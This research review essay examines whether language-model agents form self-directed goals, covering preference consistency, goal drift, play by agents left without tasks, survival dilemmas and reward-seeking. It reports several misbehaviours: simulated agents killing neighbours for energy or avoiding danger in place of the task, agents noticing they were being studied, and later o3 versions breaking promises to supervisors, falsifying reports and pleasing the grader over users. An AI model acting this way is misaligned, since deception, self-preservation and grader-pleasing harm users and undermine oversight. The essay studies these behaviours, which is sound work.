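The remaining cycles also seem to be more than noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models with public weights compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed,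 the models produced such cycles too often and too strongly for random fluctuation around a single ranking to explain.

A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Such a mixture can produce a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. For example, if a model picks at random among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each time it chooses, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

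The number of rankings needed did not consistently fall with model size. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking and the smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two. For jokes, the larger model needed about three and the smaller needed one. These results don't directly contradict the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, because jokes are harder to rank against each other than outcomes as different as a parrot and a change in the law. But they show that a low rate of cycles over a wide range of outcomes can hide unstable preferences among similar ones.

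Other tests have found inconsistencies. MINT Research improves the option a model prefers out of two and checks whether the model still prefers it. A consistent model would, but models sometimes fail this test. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models how much a person would pay for flights, flats and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the answers. That result is less relevant to goals, since the models were estimating what somebody else wanted.

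### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Even perfectly consistent choices might not act as goals. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by promising models the outcomes they had chosen. Seven models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of lives in different countries. The preferences fitted to these choices were very consistent and predicted 94% of new choices.

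The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. Language models that couldn't see the promise judged 8,400 pairs of entries. Leaving out ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

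The models could have written better, since their entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a direct appeal for effort. They wrote worse when the entry was for a harmful cause, which most models are trained to avoid helping, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause.

This experiment resembles an animal test in which the experimenter varies the value of a reward and measures how hard the animal works for it. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or they may have treated good writing as the assigned goal whatever it would pay for. But the result is still a serious problem for anyone who takes consistent answers as evidence of self-directed goals, because a model can rank outcomes consistently without doing any more to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

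### Longer tasks and smaller errors

Success at long tasks is better evidence of steadiness, because an agent that kept changing its aim would fail them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November finding that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, which means growth of a little over threefold each year. ErnestScribbler warns that the trend could be distorted if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more expert than those timed on the easier ones, which outsiders can't check without more data.

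Such work demands high reliability. By a rough calculation, if a task takes 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it, an agent that succeeds half the time makes such a mistake only about once every 1,400 steps. The best agents must therefore either make very few serious mistakes or notice them and return to the goal. Either way, they pursue an assigned goal more steadily than earlier agents did.

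This doesn't contradict the findings on error incoherence. Suppose a model's error falls from 4 to 1 while its variance falls from 2 to 0.9. Its error incoherence rises from 50% to 90%, even though its answers vary less than before. The hot mess study examines the kind of failures that remain, while task length depends on how many there are.

### Goal drift under pressure

METR's tasks seldom give an agent a reason to abandon its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by contrast, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, told them either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and then used emails and news articles to push them towards the other aim without ordering them to change. The drift score compares this run with an undisturbed one. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal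 when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

More capable models were not always steadier. When an ordinary prompt told the agents to maximise profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ended with drift scores above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A prompt that stated the goal forcefully and told the agents to ignore emissions greatly reduced the drift, proportionally more in the two more capable models. Appeals to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm caused the most drift. Concerns that looked legitimate may therefore have influenced the more capable models more, unless the prompt ruled them out.

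Another version tested whether agents would keep pursuing a temporary goal after it had ended. The prompt told the agent to seek profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Agents generally drifted more through inaction, failing to sell the old stocks even when they bought the right new ones.

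Arike and colleagues thought it more likely that GPT-4o mini was continuing the pattern set by its own past behaviour than that it had come to value profit for its own sake. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Their explanation seems to fit these results, though few of the correlations behind it were statistically significant. This behaviour resembles habit, but repetition within one conversation was enough to produce it, without any reward.

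### Newer models and inherited drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps, while GPT-4o mini still did.

The newer models were less steady when they took over from a weaker agent. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then gave its whole record to a newer model, along with the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning generally recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Across all the fund experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully once the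 prompt specified that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal.

In the test most relevant to self-directed goals, the researchers edited the standing prompt after 15 steps, without announcing it, to replace the instruction to maximise profits with one to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profits, which fits the definition of a self-directed goal because they were no longer instructed to do so. But they may have continued because the record was full of profit-seeking, because the incoming messages now favoured profit, or because they didn't notice the edit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first.

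GPT-5.1 resisted emails that argued against its goal but dropped the same goal when its instructions changed. A model that had come to pursue profit for its own sake should have resisted the new instructions too. This fits the view that more capable models more steadily follow whoever sets the goal, at least in a case where the authorised goal was clear.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department, where the prompt told agents to prioritise insured patients but they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed the instruction, and they recovered from inherited drift more easily than in the fund simulation. A low drift score here means leaving critically ill people to wait, so steadiness isn't always desirable. Differences between the two simulations, including how complicated the choices were, make it hard to generalise from either.

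### Decline over many steps

An agent can also keep its goal and fail because it makes more and more mistakes. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a study from September, measured this in nine models, several of them old or small. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and one mistake is fatal, its chance of completing *H* steps is

P(success) = r^H

An agent completes 16 steps 19% of the time when *r* is 0.9 and 85% of the time when *r* is 0.99. A curve of this shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

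The hardest test asked agents to follow a hidden chain, where each link revealed only the next one. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links. With 16 links, none succeeded more than a third of the time:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
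| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Larger models were generally more reliable per step, but the correlation with size was weak (0.36). Qwen2.5-7B beat a much larger model from the same family at 16 links, which suggests that chance considerably affected the results at that length.

In other tasks, Mittal shortened the history that the agent could see, and performance fell faster with each added step. The models apparently needed the record of their earlier work, so long text did not seem to be the main problem. Over long runs, accuracy per step dropped from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents that had made a mistake rarely recovered.

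Mittal concludes that every model must eventually collapse if the task is long enough, but this follows from the formula only if agents never repair their mistakes. The longer-range forecasts are also doubtful. Mittal uses an average reliability of 0.61 to project 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is only about 2%, so the projection can't come from that average alone. The study also left out the models that can now finish a week's work, so its results describe how weaker agents fail. Those agents seem to lose skill or lose their place in the task rather than change goals.

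### Which kinds of steadiness rise with capability

The best-supported finding is that newer models pursue assigned goals more steadily. They finish much longer tasks and withstand pressure that made older models drift. Capability explains only part of this, because models released within months of each other differed greatly in how they handled another agent's drift, and a clearer prompt sometimes mattered as much as a better model. Developers' training methods probably account for some of the difference.

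Stated preferences also became more consistent with scale in the 2025 comparison, but later tests found structured cycles in them. The preferences also did not make models work harder. The consistency of errors does not change regularly with model size. A more capable model can therefore be better at reaching its goal and still fail in different ways from one attempt to the next.

None of these comparisons measured whether more capable models adopt more goals of their own. In every test of drift, the experimenters supplied both the original goal and the competing one. In the closest case, two models kept seeking profit after the instruction had changed. If anything, this case is evidence against such a trend, because reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to give up the old goal.

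## Experiments with agents that have no assigned task

To find out whether a model sets its own goals, researchers have to run it without a task and watch what it does.

Biologists learn a lot by watching animals without rewarding them, because they can see what the animals do for reasons other than food. Wright (2026) mentions in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* that rats like rough-and-tumble play, especially after time alone, and that octopuses play with Lego bricks much as babies play with blocks. If an animal plays without being trained or fed to do so, its reasons for playing are probably its own.

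A rat alone in a box still sniffs, grooms and wanders around, but a language model does nothing until a program sends it text, which developers have trained it to treat as a request. An experimenter therefore has to start any "spontaneous" activity, and even the instruction "do what you want" assigns a goal, although almost any activity would satisfy it.

### Starting an agent without giving it a task

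Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in repeated cycles. Each model ended a cycle by writing a private note, which the program fed back to it at the start of the next one. The models could also store memories and message a human operator, who usually wrote only in reply. The prompt described the model as an agent with no task, "designed for continuous exploration", that could do what it wanted, but added that it "must proactively choose what to explore". A model that started exploring was therefore partly following instructions.

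*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT, put a coding assistant in control of a body on a simulated island. Each session opened with the word "Begin". The assistant often ended its turn, and a program then prompted it not to stop and to continue doing whatever it wanted. A character file described the assistant as naturally curious and easily bored.

That file seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Five more agents with no such file and a much shorter system prompt took up a similar range of activities. But they still received the automatic reply, and their memory files came with instructions that recommended recording techniques and noting what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Those instructions may have prompted some of the agents' experiments.

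*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that could read and write files and whose prompt encouraged curiosity. Whenever the user gave no task, the program required the agent to write one for itself before doing anything else, so the agent could choose its task but could not choose to go without one.

### What the agents chose to do

Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

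| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Building a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 run began with ant colonies, whose scent trails have inspired methods for finding short routes. The model proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It could not run the program, so it traced the program's steps in its reasoning and found four bugs. In a Gemini run, the model predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its stored notes instead, then designed another experiment with a vaguer prediction. An Opus run took up the puzzle of whether a ship stays the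 same when all its planks are replaced, then turned to what kind of consciousness the model might have.

The patterns clearly depended on the model. If the seven project-building runs had fallen at random among the 18, the chance that they would include all six runs of some pair of models would be about 1 in 177. Szeider used settings that made the models' word choices nearly or completely predictable, which probably made repeated runs more alike. Repeated runs could still differ, though, since Grok 4 produced all three patterns under such settings.

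Szeider attributes these tendencies mainly to training. Models trained heavily on finishing tasks may treat any open-ended prompt as a project, and other training may favour reflection. Such a tendency can be stable without being a goal. Opus 4.1 could write about its own nature in every run because the prompt described an unusual existence in cycles, without trying to achieve anything.

None of the 18 agents asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is some evidence against the idea that agents with no assigned task immediately seek power, but the runs were short and the agents' tools let them do little more than take notes and send messages.

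The island offered much more to do, with hills, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock that produced new cubes when it hit something hard enough. Cloos and colleagues left 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 there for 30 hours. Every hour they restored the island and cleared each agent's conversation, but the agents kept their files. The agents perceived the island only through text listing the positions and shapes of objects.

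All 13 agents started with the same model, files and island, but their histories soon diverged. They built towers, climbed, drew figures with the cubes and invented simple versions of bowling and basketball. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another spent most of its time making figures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

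Nachkov and colleagues' agent, which used the small model Qwen3-4B, was less inventive. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that tested for square numbers or perfect numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues suggest that the model chose them because they are common in its training data.

### What thirty free hours taught

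Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 island agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 copies that had never been on the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No time on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
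| Throw a block onto the Spire from below | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two reached only four blocks | Similar overall, and all taller than four blocks |

The model's weights had not changed, so the advantage had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by deleting particular passages. When they removed every mention of making new cubes with the rock from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks stayed the same. Another agent had discovered that a block flies much higher if thrown in mid-jump, which the island's designers had not known. Without its notes on this, it took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the Spire.

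The files also preserved mistakes. One agent had written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting this false belief improved its towers.

These results show that the agents learned something useful, but not why they had been active. The rats that wandered through a maze before anyone put food in it also learned their way around, which they could do without setting themselves the goal of mapping it. Cloos and colleagues also had no comparison group that spent 30 hours on assigned exercises, so it is unclear whether free choice helped the agents learn or whether any 30 hours of varied activity on the island would have done as much.

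### Burghardt's criteria for play

Cloos and colleagues identify four signatures of play in the agents' behaviour. The agents made up rules, returned to activities in altered forms, engaged in make-believe, and set goals that they readily changed or dropped. These signatures come partly from theories of human games, which a model trained on human writing may find easy to imitate. Criteria designed for animals that can't describe what they are doing make a useful second test. The psychologist Gordon Burghardt proposed five in *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), and behaviour has to meet all of them to count as play:

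- It does not fully serve its usual function at the time.
- It is spontaneous, voluntary or rewarding in itself.
- It differs from the serious version of the behaviour, for example by being exaggerated, incomplete or out of order.
- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid form.
- The animal is well fed, healthy and free from serious stress.

The island agents best meet the requirement that behaviour be repeated without being rigid. The agent that favoured ground figures made one in each of 25 consecutive sessions, and it varied them by checking a list of its earlier figures and choosing something new. The hourly resets contributed to this pattern by clearing the ground and sending the agent back to its list.

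A sailboat made of cubes had no practical function, but neither did anything else on the island, since the agents needed no food and had no enemies. One could equally argue that every activity had the function of complying with the request to continue. The agents were free from hunger and danger only because neither was possible. Animals tend to play less when food is short. Testing for a similar effect in agents would require a world where they have to gather resources to survive, as in simulations modelled on Sugarscape.

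It is harder to judge whether the behaviour differed from a serious version. An observer can compare a puppy's gentle bites in play with its hard bites in a fight. On the island, the closest comparison would be between towers that agents built in their free time and towers they were assigned to build. Cloos and colleagues compared how well agents did the assigned tasks, but not how they built in the two situations.

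The requirement that play be spontaneous or rewarding in itself is the hardest for these agents to meet. They kept ending their turns, and only the automatic reply kept them going. Before Cloos and colleagues introduced the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops. Even in the main runs, some agents answered several requests to continue with a single full stop. A bored animal may also stop playing, but the amount of prompting these agents needed makes it doubtful that they were playing.

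One agent's attempt at juggling provides better evidence. Its program reported 50 successful rounds with two blocks in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to land, so it had mostly been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled its record and tried again under stricter rules. This is a little like outcome devaluation, because the record lost its value and the agent's behaviour changed. An agent that had only learned to announce successes would have kept the record. But developers also train coding assistants to check their results, so the agent may have been applying that habit to a game.

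Burghardt agrees that the behaviour meets some of his criteria, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. InternetUA's *ШІ-агентів залишили наодинці без жодних завдань* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu thinks the models may really be playing, but that the paper doesn't show it. Phillip Isola, one of the study's authors, told MIT Technology Review that the system did not "suddenly magically decide to play", since it had learned from human culture and engineers had trained it. This explains the origin of the tendency but doesn't settle whether it is play, since a puppy's playfulness has an origin too.

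### Choosing from a list of goals

Agents' choices on an open island are hard to compare with people's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller world, a game in which players learn to brew potions. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions as the goal and then tried a sequence of two or four ingredients. The game showed only whether the recipe was right. Some recipes contained clues to others. After 144 turns of choosing their own goals, players took a surprise test on all the potions.

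The 175 people who played got no extra pay for learning recipes and didn't know about the test. Even so, they gradually explored the potions, and many later cycled through the recipes they had learned. They brewed the potion they had chosen on 40% of turns and got 64% right on the test. In effect, they had set themselves the goal of learning the recipes.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people while choosing their own goals but much worse on the test. They tended to find an easy recipe and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favoured easy potions and repeated its choices, but it did badly throughout. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, did badly too, although it seldom chose the same potion twice in a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It scored nearly perfectly on the test, and its choices resembled people's in several respects.

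One of the measures was entropy, which is high when a player spreads choices evenly:

H = −Σ p log p

Here *p* is the share of turns on which the player chose a particular potion, and the sum runs over all six potions. With natural logarithms, a player who chooses all six equally often scores 1.79, and one who always chooses the same potion scores 0. Choosing one potion 90% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time gives a score of 0.49. People averaged 1.67. Most of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored lower.

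Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 50 times and found much less variety between runs than between people. Three of the models also favoured the first potion on the list, a preference unrelated to learning. Asking models to act like the human participants helped little. Reasoning step by step reduced GPT-5's drop on the test but left its choice of goals largely the same.

A model that keeps repeating an easy recipe may lack curiosity, or it may be trying to do well. If it takes "correct" as a sign of what the experimenter wants, it will keep producing correct answers, treating a free choice as an assigned goal. A useful follow-up experiment would remove the feedback once the model knows a recipe and test whether it then tries something else.

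### Tests for a self-directed goal

None of these studies shows that an agent would keep a goal of its own once the prompt stopped inviting it to choose one. The simplest check is to vary the prompt, telling some copies that they are free to do what they want, explicitly allowing others to stop, and giving the rest only the time of day. If only the first group starts projects, the projects are probably responses to the prompt. The experimenter should also hide signs of the experiment from the agents, because an agent that suspects it is being watched might produce whatever it thinks observers would enjoy. In early island runs, some agents worked out from nearby folders that they were being studied and began to write notes about what the experiment was testing.

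Returning to the same project after a restart is stronger evidence of a goal than a single burst of activity, but an agent can do this for other reasons. Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes chose the same task in run after run because it had not recorded that the task was already done. When it stored the task, the action and the result together, its choices became more varied.

Good memory creates the opposite problem. After a restart, an agent's own notes are simply text in its prompt, and it may follow them as it would follow a user's instructions. Suppose that an agent has been drawing figures for ten hours. The experimenter could restart several copies with different files:

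1. One copy gets its files unchanged.
2. Another gets the same files without any mention of the drawings.
3. A third gets the full files, labelled as notes left by a previous occupant who no longer needs the work.
4. A fourth gets blank files, to show how often a new copy starts drawing anyway.

If the copy whose notes don't mention the drawings draws no more often than the new one, the project was stored in the notes. If the third copy continues the drawings as faithfully as the first, it is probably treating any notes as a list of things to do. Each version would need many repeats, since even identical agents on the island behaved differently.

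Another sign of a goal is what an agent will give up for it. Long hours don't tire a model, so pursuing the goal has to damage something else the agent has chosen to do. For example, the experimenter could let an agent start both a tower and a set of drawings, then make each new drawing use up cubes from the tower. If the drawings were only a way to fill the time, the agent should readily switch to something that doesn't damage its other work. Tagliabue and Dung used the same idea when they charged agents fees to enter certain rooms.

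The experimenter could also interrupt the agent with a short assigned job, or mention another game without asking it to play, to see whether it returns to its own project unprompted. The existing evidence gives little reason to expect this. Nachkov and colleagues' agent changed its choice of tasks when users commented on them, then lost the new direction because it hadn't stored the comments. The Opus 4.1 run that began with the puzzle about the ship changed course when the operator criticised its reasoning, and ended on mortality after the operator mentioned being mortal. But it kept returning to the question of its own nature, so its broad interest was steadier than its particular projects.

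An agent that passed all of these tests might have got its goal from training, but the goal would still be self-directed. The clearest case would be an agent that returned to its own project after the experimenter replaced "do what you want" with a different task.

### Weaker and stronger models

Only the island study included a planned comparison between weaker and stronger models. Cloos and colleagues ran 13 agents on each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and used only the first ten hours of the Opus runs to match the length of the other runs. Claude Opus 5 scored the transcripts for the four signatures of play without being told which model had produced them. Scores rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus, and Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on every signature.

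This is the most direct evidence so far that more capable models do more when nobody gives them a task, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the score was a total over all of an agent's episodes, so a score five times as high could mean five times as many episodes rather than more playful ones. Second, the judge was a language model. Szeider found that six models disagreed widely when rating how much conscious experience the same histories showed, with ratings for a single history ranging from 1 to 9 out of 10. Judging play may be easier, but the scores would be worth checking against ratings by human observers.

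Skill also affects the score. The judge counted only activities with a visible result on the island, so an agent that wanted to build a bridge but couldn't place the blocks would get little credit. To separate inclination from ability, researchers could first ask each model to build towers, draw figures and climb, then compare the results with what it does in its free time. The blocks world study made a similar comparison between models' actual results and those expected if they fully used their abilities.

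Other results from the island suggest that capability isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 is a highly capable model, but agents running on it took up far fewer activities than those running on Opus 4.7 and spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. Agents running on Kimi K2.6 also took up far fewer activities than the Opus 4.7 agents. Differences between the agents' coding assistants and standard prompts may account for part of this.

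Szeider compared different companies' models without ranking them by capability, and Nachkov and colleagues tested only one model. Molinaro and colleagues found no simple order among models, since GPT-5 kept repeating easy recipes while Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. None of the studies measured whether stronger models pursue self-chosen goals for longer or give up more for them. The rise from Haiku to Opus may therefore mean that stronger models generate more goals without pursuing them more strongly.

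## Experiments in which survival or reward competes with the task

An agent with no assigned task gives up nothing when it starts a project of its own. A harder test is to give the agent a task that conflicts with something else it might want. If it abandons the task, that other thing may be one of the agent's own goals.

But the competing outcome must not also help with the task. Staying in operation helps with most tasks (the argument for instrumental convergence), so an agent that avoids danger may just be protecting its chance of finishing. The instructions must also be clear, because an agent may drop a task if it thinks its user would want it to. Researchers have tried this design with survival in a simulated world and with approval from the grader, the program that scores a model's answers during training.

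### Energy, death and a poisoned path

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for resources. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one, while a cell with food provides 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies and disappears. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to produce offspring.

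The prompt did not tell the agents to survive, but it hinted at that goal. At each step it listed an agent's energy, its descendants and its age in "steps survived", much like the score display in a video game. The agents generally gathered food, and when GPT-4o mini agents could reproduce without limit, their numbers grew exponentially. A model that has learned how such games work could behave this way without having survival as a goal.

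Masumori and Ikegami then set up two dilemmas. In the first, two agents start side by side with 20 units each and no food. Each can last about 20 steps by staying still, and killing the other roughly doubles that. In the second, the agent's task is to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. Some agents have a safe path, while others have to cross a poison zone, and their prompt includes a warning that any agent that steps into it will die soon.

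| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the prompt called it a game | Obeyed on the safe path | Obeyed on the poisoned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
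| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80%, though the abstract attributes such rates to "the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are newer, never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each condition probably had six trials, and GPT-4o's 83% would mean five attacks.

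If the treasure results track capability at all, they suggest that danger interferes less with the task in more capable models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, while three smaller models and GPT-4o mostly refused to enter the poison. Masumori and Ikegami acknowledge this pattern but still conclude that larger models are more aggressive and that the problem may grow. The attack rates they report don't support that as a general rule.

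The refusals are also doubtful evidence that the models put survival before the task. The three models that always obeyed advanced 6.7 cells on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so they seem to have died about halfway without reaching the treasure. An agent that stayed out of the poison therefore gave up little chance of completing the task. A fairer test would guarantee that the agent could deliver the treasure but would die afterwards.

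When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They suggest that the earlier attacks may therefore have reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the added sentence changed none of the rules, so the model may have been playing a role in both versions. With six trials per condition, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time.

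Outcome devaluation could help test whether a need for energy explains the attacks. An experimenter could give one copy of GPT-4o thousands of units of energy in advance, as one lets a rat eat its fill, and give an identical copy only 20. If the copy with more energy attacked just as often, a need for energy would be a poor explanation.

### Weeks in a simulated world

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) describes a more recent project that runs agents for much longer. Emergence World, a platform from the AI company Emergence, runs groups of agents for weeks or months. It has more than 40 virtual environments and supplies live news and weather from the internet. Some of the agents went on crime sprees, which the researchers attribute to the agents having had time to develop distinct personalities.

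The long runs are an advantage over the two dilemmas, which end within a few dozen steps. But so much happens in this world that it is harder to find out why an agent committed a crime. It may have learned from its neighbours, the news or its own notes, and nobody can repeat a run exactly because the news feeds are live. To test the researchers' explanation, one could run identical groups on recorded news and erase the agents' memories every day in half of the groups. If the groups with erased memories committed as many crimes as the others, long development would not be the cause. The reports of self-destruction also fit poorly with a simple drive to stay alive.

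### Teaching a model what its grader wants

People might expect an AI to pick up the goal of survival from human writing, but the goal of pleasing a grader could come from the training that makes models capable. A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Models of either kind behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

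Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one style of programming and another authority wants the opposite. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.
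2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and an identical copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks without stating either preference, and counted how often each style appeared.

If the styles are double and single quotation marks, the measure is

grader gap = P(double | grader wants double, users want single) − P(double | grader wants single, users want double)

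If the two copies use double quotation marks 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues included a second authority because, in preliminary experiments, models taught the preference of only one authority assumed that others shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style, and reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law.

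The method resembles outcome devaluation because the copies learn the new facts away from the task and are not rewarded during the test. A model that used double quotation marks purely from habit, because graders had rewarded them before, would keep using them regardless of what was in the documents.

### Later versions followed the grader more

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other, so later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever they had read. The rise was clear in some tests but small or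 uncertain in others.

The most striking test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could not complete its programming task without that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents taught | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
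| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. When the late version had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one, so it was not simply more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

Some versions also wrote about their graders without any such documents. Højmark and colleagues describe an example in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A late version was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. They don't rely on this written reasoning as a measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down.

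To check the method, the researchers tried it on models whose aims they already knew. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leadership. A model trained to please users showed the expected preference in one set of tests, but leaned slightly towards the grader in three others. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

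### Is pleasing the grader a self-directed goal?

These results bear on whether training for capability creates goals that nobody assigned, because no user asked o3 to please a grader and its developers did not want it to do so at users' expense. The four versions come from the same training run and differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had received, so fewer other differences could explain the results than in a comparison of models from different companies. Capability presumably rose with the amount of reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether greater skill or the rewards themselves produced the change.

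The behaviour partly fits the definition of a self-directed goal. In the tests of programming style, the model favoured the grader although the prompt didn't tell it to. In the honesty test, breaking the promise also completed an assigned task, so the model was choosing between two things people had asked for. Højmark and colleagues mostly used short tasks, which can't show whether a model would keep seeking the grader's approval over time or after setbacks. The tasks also don't distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim.

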